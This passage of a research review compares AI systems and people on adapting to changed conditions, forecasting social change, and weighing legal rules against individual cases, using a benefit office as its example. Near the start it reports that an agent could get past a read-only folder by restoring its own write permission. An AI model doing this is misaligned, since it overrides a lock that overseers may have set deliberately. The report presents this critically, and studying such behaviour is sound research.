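Accuracy on the original tasks was a poor guide to how well a model adapted. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change (94.5% against 89.4%) but clearly lower after it (61.9% against 74.2%). An office that chose a system by its accuracy on last year's cases could therefore choose the one that adapts worse. The gap between a model's scores before and after the change can also mislead, because a model that starts with a low score has less room to fall. GPT-OSS-120B's gap on the second set was only 14.7 points,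 but its score fell from 28.0% to 13.3%, a loss of more than half of its successes.

The researchers also told the agents exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. On average this recovered 71.7% of the gap, so an agent that had lost 20 points would regain about 14. Offices know about many changes in advance, such as a new statute or a new form. Telling the system about them takes little effort and may prevent most of the loss, but it doesn't help with changes nobody in the office has noticed.

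Singh and colleagues had an AI judge label each step of the agents' attempts to find where they went wrong when nobody told them about the change. In almost all attempts, the agents at least interacted with the part that had changed. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was different about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3% and 47.1%. The weaker models often repeated what had failed. Strong and weak models therefore differed mostly in diagnosis and revision. GPT-5.5 rarely failed once it had recognised the change, but it didn't recognise it in about one attempt in five.

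These labels correspond closely to the first three steps of adaptive judgement: noticing, diagnosing and changing course. The study therefore shows machines taking all three steps, often successfully, but it didn't test whether the new course was defensible. Singh and colleagues say that an agent facing a read-only folder could adapt by restoring its own write permission. That may be fine on a test computer, but in a benefit office somebody may have locked the folder for a good reason. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by harmful or forbidden means, and they recommend assessing its behaviour as well as its success.

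Training can improve adaptation. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, only on ordinary tasks, its success on the original tasks rose from 36.3% to 56.9%, but its success on altered tasks rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%, so the gap grew. When half of the training tasks were altered, its success on new altered tasks reached 29.5%, and 37.9% when it also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. However, the same software produced the altered tasks for both training and testing. On a different set of tasks, training on altered tasks raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

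It is hard to tell how well these results apply to current systems. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% a few months later, so the newest models may well have smaller adaptation gaps. The study also compared the agents only with each other, so we can't tell whether a drop from 97.0% to 74.5% is worse than an experienced system administrator's would be. And each altered task contained only one deliberate change, so the results may not carry over to events like a pandemic, which change many things at once.

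### How people and models learn a new game

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues asked people to play the public ARC-AGI-3 games while thinking aloud. They compared 144 successful games from 64 people with 250 published attempts by AI models. Most of the comparisons use the 119 successful attempts by models with extra software for memory and planning.

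People were more willing than the models to work with a rough idea of the rules. Players described some rule without its details, for example that an enemy "follows" them, in half of the human games, compared with 14.3% of the models' games. One model instead recorded the five rows that an enemy patrolled and worked out that a round trip took eight moves.

People also explored more freely than the models. Of the actions people took at least partly to learn something, 40.6% explored an unfamiliar situation with no particular hypothesis, compared with 10.7% for the models. In both groups, about 49% of such actions tested a specific idea. The gap in free exploration may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers put 35.5% of the models' actions, but almost none of the people's, into a mixed category.

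People and models both drew analogies with things they knew from elsewhere, in about a quarter of the human games and a fifth of the models' games. Both also corrected roughly three quarters of the wrong conclusions the researchers identified (11 of 15 for people and 451 of 593 for the models). Models write down far more of their conclusions, so these totals don't show that people were wrong less often. But the models usually understood a rule sooner, about 24 actions after first encountering its effect, compared with about 91 for people.

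The correction rates are probably too high for both groups, because the comparison includes only games that ended in a win. It leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, perhaps because they never abandoned a wrong idea. An AI model did much of the labelling, though the researchers checked samples by hand and found few errors.

Rough ideas could be an advantage when conditions change. If the enemy's patrol route moved by one row, the exact record would be wrong, but "it follows me" might still be good enough. Similarly, a caseworker who remembers that the deadline exists to stop people reopening old decisions might handle a postal strike better than one who remembers only the number of days. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues did not change the rules mid-game to see who recovered faster.

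### From closed tasks to public services

The best AI systems can now learn closed, unfamiliar worlds with fewer actions than most people need, and agents can often work around a single broken assumption. But nobody in these studies tested a system on a public service, which differs in ways that could matter a great deal.

In a game the screen shows when a level is complete, and in the terminal tasks a program checks the result, but a benefit office may never hear from a claimant it wrongly refused. Wrong moves also do little harm in a game. The people in the study by Liu and colleagues made 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal and recovered from 916 of them. People can learn a game well this way, but in a benefit office each failed attempt could be a decision about someone's rent. This is a reason to value systems that learn from few actions, though even they have to try something before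 they can learn from it.

The games' rules also stay the same whatever the player does, while employers who learn how inspectors choose their targets may change their behaviour, as in the formula for feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that future tests should include hidden causes, delayed effects and chance, which would bring them closer to such situations. Finally, the goal stays fixed in all of these tests, so they can't show what a system does when people change their minds about what a rule is for.

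A more direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could take several hundred real late appeals, add a postal strike that appears only in scattered details of the files, and give the same files to caseworkers and to agents without mentioning the strike. They could compare how many in each group noticed the pattern, what they concluded from it, and whether they accepted the appeals, asked for more evidence or told a superior. Marking the responses would be the hardest part, because experienced officials could probably agree that a strike excuses a late letter but might disagree about how much proof to ask for, leaving no agreed standard to mark against.

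## Whether AI or people foresee social change better

Forecasting contests avoid the problem of how to mark answers, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. AI systems also can't have memorised the answers, because nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are made. Forecasting is therefore the cleanest test of judgement about a changing society, although it tests only one part of judgement, estimating what will happen.

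A common measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it doesn't happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, and someone who always answers 80% has to be right 65% of the time to match that.

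### ForecastBench and its critics

ForecastBench, an ongoing contest, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were exceptionally accurate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, Cassi AI's, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a lead as large as the one measured about 41% of the time.

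Each round has 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the scores. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices and conflict records. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute considers market questions the better test because they often concern novel, one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these too, which no AI system had done before.

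Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in its reply *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. AI systems have improved since then, but the human baseline has not been updated. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and made few updates, although they normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and teams have done better than individuals in trials. Good Judgment adds that many questions suit machines because a database can settle them. Even one of the institute's examples of a market question asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. AI systems may also just copy the market, as one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

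The institute had warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Dominus examined the copying problem. All entrants, including the superforecasters, saw a market price from ten days before the forecasts were due. ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score on the due date from each forecaster's score, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 market questions and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's system had a difference of −0.0220 on a different set of questions, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely.

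Most entries did much worse. Of 527, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entries, since the due-date price reflects ten more days of news than the price in the prompt. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the older price. An office that bought a typical system because of the headline about parity might therefore get something less useful than a free market price.

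The best system probably does more than copy the market. Critics and supporters had singled out Cassi's system and the superforecasters before Dominus ran the tests, so looking at these two on their own is reasonable. Both beat the market by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on American interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. Such gaps have little effect on the Brier score. When the event happens, a forecast of 100% scores only 0.01 better than one of 90%.

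Good Judgment's example from 2023 is more relevant to adaptive judgement. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, market pricing shifted towards an end to interest rate rises. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Adapting well includes recognising when a shock has not changed the pattern. However, Good Judgment chose the example itself, and it is weak evidence of what a 2026 system would have done.

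### People and machines on the same questions

People and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time in the Metaculus Cup, so comparing them doesn't require an old human baseline. The Cup is the most popular tournament for people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. AI systems can enter but don't receive prizes (Metaculus, 2026). Each season has about fifty questions, and the entrants whose forecasts are closest to the right answer for longest earn the most points.

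AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Cup that closed on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. One question was whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

With only fifty questions, luck can strongly affect the rankings. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compared the spring top ten with the standings partway through the summer season and found that only two of the people and two of the AI systems were in the top ten again. The people who enter also may not be the world's best forecasters.

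Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and the ten best AI systems, or bots. It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots and combines each group's answers into a team forecast. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
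| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In July 2026, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus for the claim that Pros led the bots "by a large margin". *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results in September, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the summer results on 1 December. The gap between Pros and bots was not statistically significant in either season.

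The best individual forecasters may still be better than the best bots. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and Pros took the top four places in summer. Well-chosen teams of bots score close to teams of Pros, but when Metaculus combined all 274 bots in summer, their score fell to −12.08.

Winning these contests may be weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. In Telling the Future (2026), he accepts that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. People often use judgement in place of research they don't have time to do. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour, and Preseen's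 system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question.

For a benefit office, this distinction may not matter much. If a system predicts next month's appeals accurately because it has read every local newspaper, the office can still use the prediction to plan staffing. The distinction would matter if the system had to handle a situation nobody had written about.

AI forecasts are also cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. Many public offices could not have afforded human forecasts. Governments have started to use AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government.

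### Thirty new ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested whether AI could predict how the public would respond to something new. The researchers asked people and language models which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were raising money in autumn 2025, and all had started after the models' training data ended. The researchers posted the predictions online before the results were known.

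Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the projects by how often the model picked them. They also recruited 346 managers online, gave each three pairs to compare, and built one joint ranking from the answers. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without digital help.

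The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each predicted order and the real one. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order:

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the result |
|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, joint ranking | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Two strong models combined | 0.77 |

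The best model put about 79% of pairs in the right order, while the best investor got 67% right. The evidence that the model beat the managers is statistically strong, but the evidence that it beat the best investor is weaker (p = 0.063), because there were only 30 projects. Picking the best of 20 models after seeing the results also slightly overstates AI's performance. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, the correlations were slightly lower and the order of the models changed somewhat.

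The managers were bad at ordering mediocre projects but good at spotting the few big successes, which investors might care about more. Their five favourites raised 85% as much money as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's five raised 50%. Several models' picks also raised more than 83%.

When Csaszar and his colleagues combined the best model's ranking with the best investor's, accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They warn that adding human judgement as a last step can make a good forecast worse. Adding weaker models also lowered accuracy, so the damage comes from averaging a strong forecaster with a weaker one, whether a person or a machine. The researchers combined finished rankings, so the result doesn't show what happens when people and AI systems discuss a case. It also doesn't show how to identify the best forecaster in advance. Anthropic's Claude models did well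 on general tests but came near the bottom of the AI ranking in this study.

### Forecasting in an upheaval

People have forecast less well when society has changed suddenly. In May 2020, the Forecasting Collaborative asked 86 teams of scientists to predict a year of monthly figures for 12 measures of US society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties and racial bias (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). The teams had data from the previous 39 months and knew about the pandemic.

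The researchers compared the scientists' forecasts with those of three simple statistical methods that used only past data. One used the average of past values, one continued from the latest value with random steps like those in the past, and one extended a straight-line trend. The scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of the 12 series. They were also no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public, although they did better on four series.

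Beating all three methods is a demanding test because it means beating whichever one happens to suit each series. Even so, the result shows that noticing an upheaval is much easier than working out its effects. The scientists had good reason to think old patterns might fail, but mostly couldn't predict how.

In November, 120 teams made forecasts with six more months of data. They clearly beat all three methods on five series, but were less accurate than the straight line on polarisation. Across both rounds, scientists tended to do better if they had expertise in the subject, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

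Human judgement helped more in a study of trade forecasts that Cook, Lusompa and Matschke wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. They compared three purely statistical models with the average forecast of three private firms, which typically start from a model and then adjust its results by judgement. The firms' forecasts of growth in American imports and exports one quarter ahead missed by about 10 percentage points on average, and the models' by about 15.

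Nearly all of that advantage came from the first year of the pandemic. Before and after that year, the models did about as well as the firms, and two of the three models were competitive at forecasting a year ahead. This fits Paul Meehl's broken-leg case, in which a person should overrule a formula only for a rare and powerful reason.

Cook and his colleagues gave the models data up to the end of the previous quarter, while the firms could also use news from the current one, such as hospital admissions and port delays. Some of the gain may therefore have come from reading the news, which a language-model agent can also do.

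Nobody has tested today's AI forecasters in an upheaval on the scale of 2020, and their recent success might not carry over to one. In its standard prompt, Metaculus instructs its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions in a four-month contest, but it could lead to bad forecasts in the month when a pandemic begins. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, also cites evidence that models become less accurate as their training data age. Over four years, accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions, and looking up current information only partly offset the decline.

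*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues that more capable models make worse forecasts when a disruption breaks a trend. It uses games of Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which societies develop steadily until a war, a conquest or a change of regime disrupts them. A model that is good at finding trends can forecast well for a long time and then extrapolate a trend too far. Freeciv is much simpler than a real society, so the result needs further testing and is not a reason to prefer human forecasters.

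AI progress is a rapid change that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so a single miss proves little. But repeated misses in the same direction suggest that the usual method, which starts from how often something happened in the past and adjusts slightly, works poorly when the pace itself is changing.

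### What the contests leave out

An office usually wants to know what will happen if it changes a policy. This is a conditional question, which is about how likely one event is if another happens. About a year before the November post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they were working on a better test.

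Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because it doesn't show what causes what. Suppose an office may extend its appeal deadline, and these are the chances that it will wrongly refuse more than 100 sick claimants in a year:

| | Epidemic year | Ordinary year |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline extended | 50% | 10% |
| Deadline not extended | 60% | 20% |

An extension lowers the risk by 10 points in either kind of year. But suppose that half of all years have an epidemic, and that the office extends the deadline in 80% of those years and 20% of the others. The conditional forecasts are then:

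- with an extension: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%
- without an extension: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

Both figures are correct, but they make the extension look harmful because the office mostly extends the deadline when many claimants are ill. A causal forecast has to separate the extension's effect from the epidemic's.

AI may have an advantage over people because it can make many more forecasts. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no factors takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forecasts, which is unreasonable to ask of a person but takes a machine fairly little computation. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method also depends on including the right factors. For example, if nobody thinks to include an epidemic, all 1,024 forecasts could be wrong for the same reason.

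In the computer game Freeciv, researchers can see what a different policy would have done by loading a saved game, changing one decision and comparing the results, which they can't do in real life. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses the game this way, but its conditional and causal questions are only demonstrations so far, and its human comparison is a pilot. The computer players also follow fixed rules and don't adapt as real people do.

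Long-term forecasts are even harder to check. The Cup covers four months, while a pension reform or a new court system may take decades to show its full effects. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. The human record doesn't settle the question either, since Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that old forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely gave probabilities.

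Forecasters may learn the wrong habits from short contests. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that expecting slow change works well over short periods but may fail over long ones. When an answer takes 20 years to arrive, people and machines also lack the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein set as a condition.

Forecasts also don't settle what to aim for. De Neufville notes that decision-makers can rarely work out what to do from a single probability, because they also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. Even with that information, they would still have to choose. Suppose a perfect forecaster told the benefit office that a longer deadline would prevent 30 wrongful refusals a year and delay everyone else's decision by two weeks. The office's staff could still disagree about whether to extend the deadline.

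## Whether AI can weigh a rule against the case before it

An office that is debating the purpose of a deadline must still decide new claims under the existing rule. Judges are often in this position, because a rule that suits most cases can give a bad result in a particular case. Researchers have given the same cases to judges and language models to see when each departs from the law.

### A war-crimes appeal

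The first comparison reused an experiment that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published in 2016. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) explains that they asked US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal, adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same legal question. A judge who strictly followed the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

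In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave an appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Law students in the same experiment decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts, but none made GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They call the model a formalist, meaning that it decides by legal rules alone.

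Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions, which is too few to rule out that precedent had some effect on them. Sympathy also influenced the judges only "at the margins", according to the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's lecture.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

For their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used a case that Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had given to federal judges. A driver gives a friend a lift and injures the friend in an accident. The judge has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the claim. Participants had to imagine that they sat either in Wyoming, where a rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, where a standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The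 researchers also varied where the accident happened and how sympathetic each side was.

Suppose two friends who live in Nebraska have an accident just across the border in Kansas. The rule points to Kansas. Under the standard, a court would also consider where the friends live and where their relationship is centred, both of which point to Nebraska.

Lawtee reports in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in 100% of runs, while the 61 judges did so 52% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did.

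A correct decision is easy to define under the Wyoming rule but harder to define under the South Dakota standard. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it gives. Some of the decisions behind the judges' 48% error rate may therefore be permissible. Lawyers have a similar problem when they ask a model what a word ordinarily means. Judge Kevin Newsom did this to find out whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that such a question assumes there is one correct answer. Most critics have instead asked whether a model can give that answer reliably.

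However, discretion doesn't excuse most of what Spamann and Klerman found. Even under seemingly clear rules, the judges were less predictable than the researchers expected. Judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide as if they were still under the old rule, which had prevailed in America only until the 1960s. They showed some bias towards plaintiffs but none towards the more sympathetic party, so the experiment doesn't show judges bending the law out of compassion. They seem to have made mistakes or followed an old habit, or perhaps gave the place of the accident more weight than the researchers thought it deserved.

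The comparison is also a little unfair to courts. Federal judges usually have law clerks research technical questions like this one, and would seldom answer from a short experimental file alone. Spamann and Klerman published their study two years before GPT-5 came out, so the case may have been in the model's training data.

### Fallibility or wisdom

The war-crimes experiment reveals either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom", according to a Washington Post passage quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a better or worse judge.

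On the first reading, a defendant's fate shouldn't depend on how likeable he seems in the file. Defendants who can afford a good lawyer or who resemble the judge also win sympathy more easily. Kieffaber (2025) argues that anyone who values predictability in law above all should welcome an AI judge.

The second reading starts from the fact that nobody can write a rule for every case. Students followed the law more strictly than judges did, yet few people would want students as judges, so experience may have taught the judges when a strict answer is wrong. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen defend judges' discretion on political grounds in a paper summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025). They argue that when a judge asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a law, a prediction of many people's opinions, including their biases, replaces the judge's own decision about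 what the law is.

The comparison with students is suggestive, but experience could also make judges overconfident. The design of the war-crimes experiment also makes it harder to interpret the judges' decisions as wisdom. The researchers varied sympathy and precedent separately, so the defendant's character gave no indication of whether the precedent suited the case. The judges may have been merciful, but they weren't recognising that a rule no longer fit, which adaptive judgement requires.

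Experienced judges should tend to depart from a rule in the same cases if their departures usually come from wisdom. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues found one pair of magistrates who disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. At least one of the two was treating young people badly. But some rulings that no simple model could explain came from details the magistrates had mentioned at the hearing, which suggests they were paying attention to the person in front of them. Written reasons would help distinguish a magistrate who had learned something relevant from one who was merely harsh on the young.

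### Law or justice, but not both

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and fairness more broadly. In six experiments with short written cases, they collected about 50,000 decisions and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. Having to give reasons changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Asking the models to consider how sympathetic the parties were, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

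Suppose a benefit office allows no exceptions to its appeal deadline, and a claimant misses it by one day because of a stroke. An agent that behaved like these models would refuse the appeal under one instruction and accept it under the other. It might also accept an appeal that was two years late if the claimant told a moving story. The office would have decided nearly all its hard cases, one way or the other, when it wrote the instruction.

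Examples from earlier cases also influenced people more than they influenced the models. This seems to conflict with the war-crimes experiment, in which precedent strongly affected GPT-4o. The results may differ because precedent was the law in that appeal, whereas a model that already has a clear rule to apply may gain little from examples of it.

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the other two models in 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5's perfect score in the car-accident case suggests that newer models are no less formalist when the question is purely legal.

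### Newer models and real criminal cases

The best evidence on newer models suggests the opposite. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and written evidence. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One records the court's decision, another applies the statute regardless of the circumstances, and the third responds to the story without a proper legal basis.

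Each model received the evidence, the candidate statutes and comparable precedents, but not the outcome. The researchers then worked out which of the three judgments the model's decision was closest to. They considered whether the type of outcome matched and how far the sentences differed in length. These are the results for the 128 cases they used for evaluation:

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the baseless judgment |
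|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

The four top-ranked commercial models usually came close to the court's decision, and when they missed, they tended to be too rigid. The three models ranked below them, whose weights anyone can download, more often departed from the law altogether. Tu and colleagues conclude that the type of failure changes with scale. But the evidence that the top models err towards rigidity is thin, because GPT-5.6 missed only eight cases, seven of them by being too rigid.

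A model that ignored circumstances would have come close to the rigid judgment almost every time, so the top models took circumstances into account. This result may differ from Katz and Zamir's because the kinds of law differ. Their experiments set legal rules against justice, so a model that obeyed the law had to give up fairness. Criminal law usually gives courts a range of sentences and requires them to consider the circumstances, so a model can be fair by following the law. Similarly, the American regulation on late benefit appeals lets an official excuse a sick claimant for "good cause". If this explanation is right, an office could make its AI less rigid by writing exceptions into its rules.

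The benchmark treats the court's decision as the right one, so a model gets full marks for reproducing a court's bias. It also scores only outcomes, not reasons. The precedents showed the models what courts had done in similar cases, so the models may have been predicting the sentence more than weighing it. Some of the cases may also have appeared in the models' training data, although Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names.

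They also built a system around the Qwen model in which separate agents establish each element of the offence before another agent decides. It came closest to the court's decision in 85.2% of cases, up from 54.7% for Qwen alone. Replacing the audio recordings with written descriptions lowered the system's average score by 24 points, more than any other change they tried. A benefit office's AI agent that reads only the file may similarly miss things a caseworker would hear on the phone.

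### What ordinary people find reasonable

Other studies have tested whether models understand standards as ordinary people do. Patel and colleagues asked 500 people and 26 models 25 questions, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take or how many weeks someone should wait for a criminal trial. Around half of the people gave the ideal amount and the rest gave a reasonable one. The models gave only the reasonable amount, answering each question 20 times. Their answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied less, and occasionally a model in effect gave a fixed rule where people saw room for judgement.

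The models also tended to favour the government and companies more than the human participants did. The models' answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. Patel and colleagues consider these patterns suggestive and want more research. They told the models to answer without reasoning, so the results describe the models' first reactions, not what they would decide after reading a file.

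Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, looked for the considerations behind such answers by running the same scenario in many separate sessions and changing one fact at a time. In an accident case, he described a certain precaution as common practice in some sessions and as rare in others. Over more than 10,000 simulated judgments, some models gave more weight to common practice than to whether the precaution was worth its cost. People do the same, although legal textbooks emphasise the cost. Models generally responded to the considerations that mattered to people but often weighted them differently. This is a serious limitation if the task is weighing, since two officials who agree on every relevant fact can still reach opposite decisions if they weigh those facts differently.

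Researchers disagree about whether any experiment can show that a model interprets the law correctly. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that legal meaning has no accessible ground truth against which to test a model's answers. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, avoided this problem for contracts. They hid a negotiated term in a real contract and asked people and models to work it out from the rest. Laypeople were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%.

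The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed something unusual. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. The models therefore responded to the individual case, but they made most of their errors on unusual terms, where adaptive judgement matters most. Even on those terms, they did better than every group of people. But the task was to predict what two parties had written, whereas a court sometimes has to decide what the parties ought to owe each other on a question neither had considered.

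### How easily an argument moves the judge

To weigh a case properly, a judge must be open to argument without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this balance in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Stronger and weaker models wrote the arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases. A judge is too easily persuaded if a better advocate often changes the result although the facts and law are the same, but the hearing is pointless if nothing either side writes ever changes it.

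Earlier research found that larger models and models that reason before answering are harder to persuade. This resistance protects a court from clever rhetoric, but it could also hurt a claimant with a good but unexpected argument. AI judges are also sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' answers about the ordinary meaning of words changed with the phrasing of the question and with the model's family and size.

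Human judges have similar weaknesses. Wills notes that the order of the evidence can influence even legal professionals who assess criminal cases. An office that reruns files to check a model's consistency can also change the order of the evidence and the wording of the question, and have a person review any case where the answer changes. This check would not catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

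### One answer for every claimant

Katz and Zamir found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. Variation between officials is mostly noise, and removing it means similar claimants get the same treatment. But that variation also gives a claimant wrongly refused by one official a chance of succeeding with another.

Suppose each caseworker wrongly refuses 10% of sick claimants, and their errors are independent. If everyone who is refused appeals to a second caseworker, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of sick claimants will lose twice. If a single AI system also wrongly refuses 10% but decides both stages, it may refuse the same people again, so as many as 10% could lose twice. Real caseworkers share training and habits, so their errors aren't fully independent, but the system's two decisions could be almost identical.

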